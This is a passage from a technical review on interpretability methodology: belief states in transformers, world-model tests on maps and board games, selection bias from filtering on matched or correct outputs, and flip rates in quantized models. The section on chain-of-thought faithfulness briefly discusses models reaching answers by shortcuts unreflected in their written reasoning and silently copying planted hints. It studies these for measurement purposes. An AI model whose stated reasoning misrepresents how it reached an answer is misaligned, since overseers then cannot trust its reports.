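To check that this was more than next-token information, they compared distances between pairs of belief states. Distances between the beliefs recovered from the network agreed closely with distances between the true beliefs, with an R-squared (the share of variation explained) of 0.95. The recovered distances agreed much less well with distances between next-token probabilities, with an R-squared of 0.31. Both figures measure agreement between distances, not the fit of the regression.

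The last layer could lose the distinction because the next-token probabilities are the same whether the first bit was 0 or 1. With only two tokens, only one of the 64 directions affects the output. The last layer could have represented the two histories differently along the other directions, but training didn't require this. As with prompts A and C, lower layers have to keep the difference. This doesn't explain why no single layer held all of it.

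The combined result calls for caution because joining the layers gives the regression several times as many inputs, and the shuffling and cross-validation controls that Shai and colleagues describe were for Mess3. The theory also applies more directly to recurrent networks, which carry all their information about earlier tokens in one state. A transformer can attend to earlier tokens instead of summarizing them as it goes. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the exclusive-or task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the task doesn't require a linear representation, and training happened to produce one.

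### Belief states in later work

Work since 2024 has mostly supported the finding and added detail about how transformers compute beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes that attention forces the network to depart from the ideal updating rule in predictable ways. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences produced by two random automata that respond to each other. Linear regression on the last layer recovered the beliefs about each automaton with an R-squared of at least 0.992. When they replaced the network's belief about one automaton with a belief from another sequence, its next-token predictions moved about 98 percent of the way to the correct ones for the new belief. The replacement did not have this effect for some other sources.

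All of these networks learned from the source they were tested on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) used six open models already trained on ordinary data, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They prompted each with 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models. The models' predictions improved over the prompt and then leveled off. Linear probes recovered the belief states from the part of the prompt after this leveling off. The best layer reached an R-squared between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and source.

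High probe scores alone prove little, since a good next-token predictor must represent next-token probabilities, and beliefs may be partly recoverable from those. Balcells and colleagues therefore measured how well the true next-token probabilities, or their logarithms, could predict the beliefs. For two of the four families of sources, the hidden states predicted the beliefs better than either did. This test can't work for Mess3, because its next-token probabilities already determine the beliefs. Another control was less reassuring, because in three of the four families the probes also scored surprisingly well on sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before.

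Balcells and colleagues also replaced the beliefs in the hidden states, and the next-token predictions changed to fit the new beliefs. That could happen simply because a belief contains the next-token probabilities, so they then altered beliefs only in directions that leave those probabilities unchanged. Later layers carried the altered information, but it remains unresolved whether it influenced predictions beyond the next token, which is the exclusive-or question for a large language model.

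### Maps and board games

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, applied the Myhill–Nerode idea to models' behavior, which doesn't require access to hidden states. They studied tasks where a finite-state machine determines which tokens are legal, such as giving directions through a city. A model that allows exactly the legal next tokens after every possible history also allows exactly the legal continuations. But a model that makes only small errors on next tokens can still be badly wrong about which longer continuations are legal.

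One example is a version of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until every column is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 uses no information about the board. With 1,000 rows, it still predicts a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full. Distinguishing two boards may take a long sequence of moves. For one pair with the same legal next moves, the shortest sequence that is legal on one board but not the other has four moves, while about $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves do not distinguish them.

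Vafa and colleagues devised two tests. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same true state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and uses the shortest continuations that are legal after the first but not the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also allows after the first but not the second. Precision is the share of the model's own distinguishing continuations that are in fact legal after the first but not the second.

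The main experiment used turn-by-turn directions made from Manhattan taxi rides. The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each history began with an origin and a destination. The transformers trained on shortest routes, shortest routes with simulated traffic, or random walks.

| Training routes | Top prediction legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
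|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The models do very well on the usual checks. Their most likely next turn is almost always legal, and a linear probe on the last layer usually finds the current intersection. But the models trained on shortest routes rarely allow the same continuations after two routes to the same place. The random-walk model distinguishes routes to different places almost perfectly, but half the time it fails to treat routes to the same place as equivalent. When Vafa and colleagues limited the compression test to continuations one token long, the random-walk model scored 100 percent, so checking only the next token missed the failure entirely.

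The shortest-route model produced a legal route to the destination 99 percent of the time when its turns were left unchanged. When Vafa and colleagues gave each turn a 1 percent chance of being replaced by the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability, the figure fell to 66 percent. With a 10 percent chance, it fell to 6 percent.

For the board game Othello, a model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while one trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98 and 1.00. On a seating puzzle with three people, GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression, and the best of the eight large language models tested scored 0.53. Those models are now out of date, and the puzzle test relied on their written answers instead of token probabilities. The results still show that a model can score perfectly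 on next-token checks or solved puzzles and score poorly on continuations.

### Sampled suffixes and probability thresholds

The tests can't cover every continuation. For compression, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 complete continuations from the model after the first history, then checked whether the model also allowed them after the second. The pair failed if the model disallowed even one. Because more samples can only reveal more violations, the reported scores are upper bounds. For distinction recall on the map, they checked legal continuations of up to five turns.

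They also needed a rule for what the model "allows", since a softmax gives every token some probability. They required each token to have a probability above 0.01. This makes the test a loose version of a continuation match. A token with a probability of 0.90 after one history and 0.02 after the other passes, but one that moves from 0.011 to 0.009 fails. The choice of threshold greatly changes the scores of the random-walk model, here from a separate run:

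| Threshold | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At a lower threshold, nearly everything counts as allowed by the model, so equal states are easier to recognize as equal and different states are harder to tell apart. No threshold gives a perfect score on both tests, and Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model's map is incoherent at every threshold. But at 0.0001 the model comes fairly close to perfect scores on both, so the size of its failure depends heavily on a threshold that the theory doesn't specify. The failure is clearer in the models trained on shortest routes, whose distinction recall stays below 0.35 at every threshold.

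Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call the threshold ad hoc and avoid it. They trained 24 chess models and had an opponent play against each, always choosing the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. A model failed if its most likely move was ever illegal. This test checks only the model's top-1 move, but on histories chosen to expose mistakes. On ordinary test games, the models with the most training data chose legal moves at least 99.75 percent of the time. The opponent still got every model to make illegal moves. Against one trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded in 97 percent of attempts. Against one trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded in about 39 percent, or 86 percent if the game opened with 60 random moves.

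Their results also affect how to interpret the probe scores in the taxi experiment. Linear probes could recover the chess board from the last layer, but changes to the hidden state that affected the probe's output were almost perpendicular to those that affected the predicted move. High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the recovered state to choose its next token.

Some of the failure on the taxi data may have come from short training. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained on the random walks for six passes through the data, compared with one pass for Vafa and colleagues. After six passes, a standard transformer had a compression score of 0.65. All the models they trained still scored 100 percent on the next-token check.

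Teoh and colleagues also tried training the network both to predict the next token and to make its next final state predictable from the current final state and that token. If a network meets both goals perfectly, its final state must contain everything needed to predict the rest of the text, because one can decode a token from the state, update the state and repeat. Training with this objective raised compression to 0.71. The objective conflicts with the last-layer theory in cases like the exclusive-or. With a large vocabulary, a final state that separates the two histories must also change some logits. The network can therefore satisfy both only approximately, for instance by confining the difference to the logits of tokens too unlikely to matter.

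### The cost of checking every continuation

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion two-token continuations and $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ three-token continuations. One run of the model gives the probabilities of all 50,000 possible next tokens, but comparing three-token continuations exactly still takes about 2.5 billion runs per history.

Sampling takes far less computation but can miss rare differences. If two histories differ only in continuations that make up 1 percent of the probability, 30 samples will include none of them 74 percent of the time. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about 300 samples, and the researcher still has to recognize the difference when it appears.

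Comparing continuations only up to a fixed length can also miss differences. If the example had 20 random bits instead of two, followed by a bit that records whether the number of ones was odd, all continuations of up to 19 bits would have the same probabilities after a first bit of 0 or 1. But the two histories would have no 20-bit continuation in common. Ordinary text has milder versions of this, such as a name on the first page of a story that matters only on the last.

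*The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) treats histories as equivalent if no observer with a given amount of memory could tell them apart within a given number of steps. With zero tolerance for differences, merging equivalent histories doesn't change the probability of anything those observers could see. With a tolerance above zero, histories may not fall into separate classes, because A can be close enough to B, and B to C, while A and C are too far apart.

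Exact matches are also scarce, although the exclusive-or source has plenty because every history leads to one of 36 belief states. Mess3 has infinitely many belief states, even though it has only three generator states and three tokens. Trained language models almost never produce an exact match between different prompts even at the next token, so requiring exact matches over all continuations would discard nearly every pair from natural text. Researchers can use a toy source whose true states they know, or they can compare continuations only up to a limited length and within a tolerance. The second option lets back in pairs whose futures differ only beyond that length or only in rare continuations.

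## How keeping only matched outputs biases a sample

Researchers who compare hidden states only where outputs match leave out the other cases, which are rarely typical of the data. Hard questions, for example, often fail a matching filter at a higher rate than easy ones. If the model also processes hard questions differently, the average over the remaining cases misrepresents the whole dataset. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove this bias, because the filter distorts the larger sample in the same way.

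### The selection gap

Let $X$ be the quantity a researcher measures on each case. It could be the distance between two hidden states, or a 1 or 0 that records whether some internal feature changed. Let $M$ be 1 if the case passes the filter and 0 if it fails. The selection gap is the average of $X$ over the cases that pass, minus its average over all cases. Multiplying $X$ by $M$ removes the failed cases from a sum, so

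$$E[X \mid M=1] - E[X] = \frac{E[XM]}{E[M]} - E[X] = \frac{E[XM] - E[X]\,E[M]}{E[M]} = \frac{\text{Cov}(X,M)}{P(M=1)}$$

Keeping only matched outputs shifts the mean of a measured quantity by the covariance between that quantity and passing the filter, divided by the pass rate. This is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any model and any filter. The shift is zero only if the quantity is uncorrelated with passing the filter.

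Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of easy and hard items, and within each class a match is independent of any internal change:

| | Share of all items | Outputs match | Internal change | Share of kept items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| Hard | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

The true rate of internal change is 0.40, and 70 percent of items pass. Items that both pass and change make up 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24 of the total, so the rate among kept items is 0.24 / 0.70, or about 0.34. The identity gives the same gap of about −0.06, since the covariance is 0.24 − 0.40 × 0.70 = −0.04 and −0.04 / 0.70 ≈ −0.06.

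The figure of 0.34 is correct for items whose outputs match, but it is an error to apply it to all items or compare it with another model's figure. A second model could have the same rates of internal change on easy and hard items as the first, but have outputs that match on 90 percent of hard items too. Its filtered rate would be 0.40, so it would seem to change its processing more often, although the two models change at the same rate within each class.

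*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes this problem in tests of social bias, where researchers often report the share of stereotyped answers among the questions that a model answered. Training can change which questions a model answers. The original model and a retrained version both answered only 86 percent of the questions that at least one of them answered, so their shares of stereotyped answers are calculated from different sets of questions.

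The difference between the average of the kept cases and the average of the full sample equals the share of cases discarded multiplied by the difference between the kept and discarded averages. A filter that keeps 95 percent of cases can therefore shift a rate by at most five percentage points, while one that keeps 10 percent could shift it by up to 90.

A high pass rate doesn't make the match meaningful. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model had to judge whether conclusions followed from premises. Half the conclusions were invalid, but under greedy decoding the model always answered "yes". Every pair of cases therefore has a top-1 match, and the selection gap is zero. Yet a linear probe on layer 18 distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, so it would rank a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one 96 percent of the time.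 The logit gap between "yes" and "no" also ranked them well, so a filter on probabilities would have separated many cases that the top-1 filter treated as the same.

### Shared causes and colliders

In the example with easy and hard items, difficulty affects both the output and the processing. Comparing items of equal difficulty removes the bias, because output and processing are unrelated within each difficulty level.

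Filtering can also create a relationship between two internal causes that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose a model chooses between "yes" and "no", with "yes" ahead by one logit. An alteration to the input affects two components of the model. Each one independently raises or lowers the lead of "yes" by one, with equal probability:

| Effect through component 1 | Effect through component 2 | New lead of "yes" | Top-1 match | Distribution match |
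|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | yes | no |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| −1 | +1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | no | no |

Across all four rows, the correlation between the two effects is zero. Among the three rows with a top-1 match it is −0.5, and among the two with a distribution match it is −1. A researcher who saw only the matched runs could conclude that one component compensates for the other, but the negative correlation appears only because the filter removed runs in which they moved together.

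Statisticians call a variable with two causes a collider, and the distortion from selecting on it collider bias. Joseph Berkson described it in 1946 for hospital data. Stricter matching makes the bias worse here, and comparing items of equal difficulty does not help because all four rows could come from the same item. Models may really contain components that compensate for each other, but showing this requires including the runs in which the output changed.

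### What each filter keeps

Each definition of sameness favors certain kinds of text. The tendencies below are inferred from the definitions, and the numbers are hypothetical.

A top-1 filter keeps prompts with wide margins more often than prompts with narrow ones. Prompts A and B from the earlier example have margins of 0.69 and 0.13 nats. Suppose, ignoring "maybe", that an alteration changes the lead of "yes" over "no" by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 nats. Prompts like A then keep their top token 92 percent of the time, and prompts like B 61 percent. The filter also biases the measured effect, because it removes the prompts that moved furthest toward "no". Among the prompts like B that remain, the alteration appears to increase the lead of "yes" by 0.32 nats on average, although its true average effect is zero. For prompts like A, the false effect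 is only 0.08 nats.

A small-KL filter favors peaked distributions, in which one token has most of the probability. If the logit of token $v$ changes by a small amount $\delta_v$, then

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v p(v)\,(\delta_v - \bar\delta)^2$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average change weighted by $p$. Changes to improbable tokens hardly count, and neither does a change to a token that already has nearly all the probability. With two equally likely tokens, moving their logit gap by one unit produces a KL divergence of 0.12 nats. If one of them has a probability of 0.99, the same move produces at most 0.007. A tolerance of 0.05 nats rejects the first case and accepts the second. The sample will therefore contain many predictable tokens, such as the ends of long words and closing brackets.

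Final states can differ most where the model is most confident, so a filter meant to select similar pairs could raise the average distance between their hidden states.

Continuation match favors short or formulaic text, because the KL divergence over a text adds up over its tokens. If each token contributes 0.01 nats, the total is 0.05 nats for a five-token answer and 2 nats for a 200-token answer. Requiring identical text has a similar effect. If two runs agree on each token with probability 0.99, given that they have agreed so far, they match over five tokens 95 percent of the time but over 200 tokens only 13 percent of the time. Multiple-choice answers therefore pass easily, while long derivations mostly fail. Stock phrases also pass easily, and even fairly long ones can pass, because the model is nearly certain of each token.

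### One sample from each prompt

Many studies draw one output per prompt and keep the pairs of prompts whose outputs agree. Suppose one prompt produces "yes" with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.9, and both otherwise produce "no". Their outputs agree 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58 percent of the time. If both prompts produce "yes" with probability 0.6, their outputs agree only 52 percent of the time. The filter is therefore more likely to keep the mismatched pair than the pair with identical probabilities.

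Now suppose that a dataset contains equal numbers of each kind of pair, and that hidden states differ only when the output probabilities do. Of the pairs that pass the filter, 53 percent are mismatched. A researcher who trusted the filter would report that over half the sample had different hidden states behind identical outputs, when those pairs actually have different output probabilities.

Psychologists have made a similar mistake in research on unconscious perception. They measure whether participants noticed a stimulus, and separately whether it affected their behavior, for instance by speeding up a response. They then keep the participants who scored at or below chance on the awareness test, and attribute any remaining effect to unconscious processing. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, showed why this fails by simulating 200 participants in whom a single quantity $S$ determines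 both performance $X$ and awareness $Y$:

$$X = 100\,S + 30\,e_X \qquad Y = 0.3\,S + e_Y$$

Here $S$ varies between participants with a mean and standard deviation of 1, and the $e$ terms are independent random errors. The two scores had a correlation of 0.28. Participants with an awareness score of zero or less had an average performance score of 64. The average for the whole group was 101, and a score of zero would mean no effect. The simulation contains no unconscious processing, even though the average of 64 looks like strong evidence of it.

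Random errors cancel out over a whole group, but not over people selected for low scores. Someone with an unluckily low error is more likely to be selected, so most of the "unaware" participants had some awareness that the test missed. Their performance scores have independent errors and fall closer to the group average, which is called regression to the mean. In standard deviations from the average, the expected performance score is the awareness score multiplied by the correlation between the two. Shanks gives the extreme case of replacing the awareness test with a coin toss, where the "unaware" group would perform as well as everyone else.

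For language models, the measured difference between outputs corresponds to awareness, and the difference between hidden states to performance. Reading the next-token probabilities directly removes the sampling noise at that token, but Shanks points out that any imperfect correlation between the two measures produces regression to the mean, whether or not random error is the cause.

Psychologists still disagree about the practice. A best-practice guide with 32 authors accepted it, though a minority objected. Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* that researchers should abandon it, because people can give the lowest visibility rating to stimuli they can still tell apart.

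### Keeping only correct answers

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) measured a selection gap in commercial language models. Chain-of-thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, and it is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Some tests of faithfulness include only questions the model answered correctly. This filter compares an output with a reference answer instead of another run's output, but the same identity applies.

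The test problems were short networks of integer arithmetic, in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. The model solved each problem, then separately solved a version with one intermediate value replaced. A program worked out the correct answer to the edited version, and the model "complied" if it gave that answer. The two versions were separate prompts, so Pan and Pan could score compliance even when the model got the original wrong. The results for 1,000 problems on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, were:

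| | Complied with the edit | Did not comply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer correct | 299 | 216 | 515 |
| Original answer wrong | 208 | 277 | 485 |
| All problems | 507 | 493 | 1,000 |

Compliance was 50.7 percent on all problems and 58.1 percent on those where the original answer was correct, a gap of 7.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 4.3 to 10.4). The gaps for three other models were 6.0, 2.4 and 1.6 points, and the confidence intervals for the two smallest gaps included zero.

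A positive gap is unsurprising, because complying means solving a second problem much like the first. For the same reason, compliance is a debatable measure of faithfulness. The experiment is still useful for measuring how much a common filter can change a score.

To see how much difficulty contributed, Pan and Pan grouped the problems by number of editable operations. The covariance splits exactly into a part between groups and a part within them:

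$$\text{Cov}(X,M) = \text{Cov}\big(E[X \mid D],\,E[M \mid D]\big) + E\big[\text{Cov}(X,M \mid D)\big]$$

where $D$ is the number of operations. The part between groups accounted for 42.8 percent of the GLM-5.3 gap. With a different stand-in for difficulty, based on how far the edit moved the correct answer, the share was 26.6 percent. Neither number shows how much of the gap difficulty caused. The operation count is a rough guide at best, since compliance fell from 92 percent on problems with one operation to 32 percent with seven, then rose to 55 percent with eleven. More than half the gap remains unexplained.

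Collider bias could contribute if a model sometimes reaches the right answer by a shortcut instead of through its written reasoning. In a simulation with suitable shortcuts, a model with a true faithfulness of 0.45 scored 0.50 after filtering, while one with 0.70 scored 0.31, so the filter reversed their ranking. The main experiment could not test this because it detected no shortcuts, but its detector missed any model that silently copied a correct hint planted in the problem.

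In a separate small test, Pan and Pan told models to rely on a stated value that was wrong. DeepSeek-v4-pro relied on it in all 12 cases that could reveal it and answered all 12 incorrectly, so a correctness filter would have discarded them all. When GLM-5.3 followed hints in another test, all five hints happened to be correct, so the filter would have kept those cases.

The evidence for a gap comes only from arithmetic under greedy decoding. On logic circuits, the models were almost always right, so a filter would have almost nothing to remove. The gap would be harder to measure on most questions in ordinary language, because their correct answers after an edit can't be computed.

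Pan and Pan also examined which cases 18 papers included in their analyses. Some used only correct answers, and others used every sample. Tutek and colleagues used a matching filter, keeping only questions on which a model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. Chen and colleagues used nearly the opposite rule, keeping cases in which a hint changed the model's answer to the one hinted at. Bogdan and colleagues used correct answers for one benchmark and a balance of correct and wrong answers for another. The 18 papers were not a systematic sample, so the review can't establish how common each rule is, but it shows that faithfulness scores from different papers often describe different populations.

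### Facts, guesses and the PRISM datasets

A matching filter can also leave a sample that mixes several kinds of processing. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues studied 1,209 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that disrupts the prompt's subject and then restores one internal state at a time. Restoring feed-forward layers in the middle of the network had a large effect at the subject's last token, and the team concluded that these layers recall facts.

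Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, questioned whether a correct completion always involves recalling a fact. A model might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it knows where the author was born, or because the name sounds Swedish. Their method, PRISM, builds a separate dataset for each of four situations. Causal tracing gave different results for them in GPT-2 XL:

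| Group | Which completions it contains | States with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Correct answers about well-known subjects, stable across at least five paraphrases, with no sign of a shortcut | Middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token |
| Heuristics | Stable answers about invented subjects, with one detectable shortcut such as a Korean-sounding name | No position stands out |
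| Guesswork | Answers about obscure subjects that appear for only one paraphrase | Late layers at the prompt's last token |
| Generic text | Continuations of Wikipedia sentences where the next word is not a fact | Late layers at the prompt's last token |

An answer counted as stable if it stayed among the model's three most likely tokens. Two Llama 2 models led to the same conclusions.

Saynova and colleagues then combined the three groups of factual prompts in roughly equal parts. The mixture reproduced the 2022 pattern, although 67 percent of its prompts came from groups that don't clearly show the pattern on their own. Of the original 1,209 prompts, they found 510 that might involve heuristics and about 478 that likely involved exact recall. The 2022 finding still has support, since the exact-recall group shows the pattern more clearly than the mixture does, but it may apply only to recalled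 facts and not to correct completions in general.

The groups are imperfect because the checks can show that a shortcut was available but not whether the model used it. The checks also found no shortcut behind 1,771 stable answers about invented subjects, and the 1,322 exact-recall prompts for GPT-2 XL cover only 191 facts. The main results used the most probable predictions in each group, but the least probable ones showed larger effects at the last token. Some of the apparent differences between kinds of processing may therefore reflect differences in the model's confidence.

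Some later work also sorts answers by how the model produced them. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) blocked the model's attention to the subject of a question and measured how much the output distribution changed. They called a wrong answer "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated wrong answers and 7,381 other wrong answers. The hidden states for associated wrong answers largely overlapped with those for correct answers. Methods that detect errors from internal signals had an AUC of 0.48 to 0.69 on the associated errors and 0.86 to 0.93 on the others, where 0.5 is chance.

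Part of this similarity follows from how Cheang and colleagues assigned the labels, but disrupting other hidden states gave the same pattern. A correctness filter can therefore separate cases the model processes alike and group together cases it processes differently.

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) still used the older kind of filter in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. They took facts from the same collection as the 2022 study and kept those with single-token answers and a large enough difference between the logits of the true and false answers. Of the facts they checked, 65.6 percent passed for Qwen3 and 44.1 percent for Mixtral. Because the filter kept different facts for each model, they treated the results as two case studies and did not attribute the differences between them to architecture. They also repeated the analysis with a looser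 filter and twice as many facts, and found the same overall pattern.

### Reducing the bias

The most direct remedy is to measure every case, then report the pass rate and separate averages for the cases that passed and failed. Researchers can often do this because they can compute distances between hidden states whether or not the outputs match. Some measurements are harder to interpret on failed cases. In the arithmetic experiment, for example, if a model gets the original problem wrong and then complies with an edit, its compliance might reflect partly faithful reasoning or coincidence.

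Keeping only matched outputs can discard the cases that contain the main finding. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests whether a model's hidden states predict the correctness of its own answers better than another model's hidden states do. Over whole datasets, the model's own states had no clear advantage, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On questions where the models disagreed, they had an advantage of about 5 percent for factual knowledge but none for mathematics.

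Stratifying means reporting results separately for similar cases, such as easy and hard items. In the opening example, this recovers the true rates of 0.2 and 0.6. Reweighting weights each kept case by one divided by its chance of being kept. Easy items get 1/0.9 and hard ones 1/0.5, which restores the overall rate of 0.40. Both methods work in this example because difficulty explains the whole relationship between matching and processing.

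Reweighting works less well on real data. When Pan and Pan reweighted the correct GLM-5.3 answers by operation count, the estimate fell from 58.1 percent to 56.4 or 55.5 percent, depending on how they estimated the chance of a correct answer. The true figure was 50.7 percent, so the adjustment removed only 23 to 34 percent of the gap. They could check this because they had measured every case, but a researcher with only the filtered sample couldn't. Reweighting also can't recover cases that never pass the filter, such as long derivations under a strict continuation filter, and weights based on difficulty don't remove collider bias.

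Researchers can also design the experiment so that outputs match by construction. Toy sources such as the exclusive-or process allow this, though the results may not carry over to ordinary text. With natural text, researchers can pair each matched case with an unmatched one that has a similar margin, length and topic, but this balances only the properties they thought to include. If they rely on sampled outputs, they can choose pairs using one set of samples and estimate the output difference again from a fresh set. Pairs that matched by luck will tend to differ more in the second set, which shows how much sampling noise affected the selection.

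Schmidt and colleagues recommend avoiding selection. They vary an experimental condition and plot both measures over the full range, looking especially for conditions in which one rises while the other falls. A researcher could similarly alter a prompt by increasing amounts and plot the distance between hidden states against the distance between outputs for every case. If the hidden distance grows while the output distance shrinks, the two can't both measure a single overall amount of change. This method doesn't require deciding which outputs count as the same, but the result may still depend on the choice of distance, because KL divergence and logit distance can rank the same pairs differently.

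## Compressed models: how shifts in probability become changed tokens

Engineers compress language models to make them use less memory and run faster. Quantization rounds the weights, so a number stored in 16 bits might take only 4. Pruning sets some weights to zero, and other methods remove whole layers. A compressed copy usually behaves almost like the original, so comparing the two is useful for studying how shifts in probability lead to different tokens.

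The original model and its compressed copy read the same text, so any difference between their next-token distributions, beyond numerical noise, comes from the weights. Usually the original model writes the text, and the researcher feeds it to both models, even where the copy would have chosen a different token. This procedure, called teacher forcing, prevents one changed token from altering everything after it. The researcher can also choose the size of the disturbance, from 8-bit weights that barely affect the output to 2-bit weights that ruin it. The comparison covers every position, so it avoids the bias that would come from keeping only positions where the outputs match.

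### Equal accuracy, different answers

Developers have mostly judged compressed models by their accuracy on benchmarks, which can hide changes in individual answers. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within about 2 percentage points of the original model's, but up to 13.6 percent of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The researchers called these changes flips. Flips exclude changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised the count on multiple-choice questions by another 20 to 40 percent.

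Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancel, even though a right answer can go wrong in several ways and a wrong answer has only one correct option to move to. Dutta and colleagues explain this balance by the gap in probability between the two most likely options. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Llama2-70B's average gap was 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. A 4-bit copy changed 5.0 percent of the right answers and 13.2 percent of the wrong ones.

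This may not be the whole explanation. If the original model were right 60 percent of the time, 3.0 percent of all answers would go from right to wrong, and 5.3 percent would start wrong and change. To keep accuracy level, more than half of the wrong answers that change would have to become right, but picking at random among the other three options would correct only one third. Dutta and colleagues note that the odds are usually better than that because the remaining options aren't equally likely.

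In the same figures, at 60 percent accuracy, compression changes 8.3 percent of all answers but only 5.0 percent of those that were originally right. A researcher who kept only the right answers would therefore underestimate how much compression alters the model.

Later work found the same pattern in newer models. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, counted the questions that both the original and the copy answered correctly, and found shifts in behavior even where accuracy was unchanged. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, compared copies of Qwen3-0.6B on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. The 8-bit copy scored 49.5 percent and the 6-bit copy 49.8 percent, yet they gave different answers to 15.8 percent of the questions. Some of this is rounding noise, since the 8-bit copy also differed from the 16-bit original on 5.0 percent. The 6-bit copy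 mostly assigned lower probability to answers the 8-bit copy was already uncertain about.

### Total variation as a count of changed tokens

Felicio tried to predict the number of changed tokens from the distance between two distributions. The October 2026 study covers 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The nine kinds of alteration included several quantization and pruning methods, layer removal, and random noise added to the weights. The texts came from mathematics problems, exam questions and Wikipedia articles. For each copy, Felicio averaged three quantities over the same positions: KL divergence from the original, total variation, and the flip rate, which here means the share of positions where the most likely token changed.

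The flip rate was close to the total variation. Their ratio had a median of 1.05, and 95 percent of copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. If the average total variation is 0.04, about 4 percent of top tokens change, so a top-1 filter would discard about 4 percent of positions. The relationship holds only for averages. At a single position, the same total variation may or may not produce a flip, as prompts B and D showed.

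A simplified case explains why the ratio is near one. Suppose only two tokens compete at each position. Their margin is $g$, so the leader has probability $s(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$. Compression changes the margin by a small random amount $\Delta$, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. The total variation at that position is then about $s(g)\,s(-g)\,|\Delta|$. If positions are spread evenly over margins, with a share $\rho$ per nat, the average is

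$$E[\text{TV}] \approx \rho\,E|\Delta| \int_0^\infty s(g)\,s(-g)\,dg = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,E|\Delta|$$

A flip requires the margin to shrink by more than its own size. A share $\rho|\Delta|$ of positions have a margin smaller than $|\Delta|$, and half the changes go in the right direction, so

$$\text{flip rate} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,E|\Delta|$$

Real text differs from this case in two ways. Narrow margins are more common than wide ones, which raises the ratio. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers it. Both effects are stronger where the model is less certain, so they largely cancel. The median ratio was 1.00 on mathematics problems and 1.21 on Wikipedia text.

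This near-equality is not guaranteed, because it depends on compression shifting logits much as random noise would. Felicio's proven upper limit on flips is much looser, and the copies reached a median of only 16 percent of it. Khan and T's experiments also suggest that rounding resembles noise. Their 4-bit copy changed 51 percent of answers, and copies with random weight errors of the same overall size changed between 45 and 68 percent. Felicio warns that fine-tuning may not behave this way. Changing the prompt may not either, since a new prompt can systematically push particular tokens up or down. A researcher comparing two prompts should therefore count flips directly instead of inferring them from total variation.

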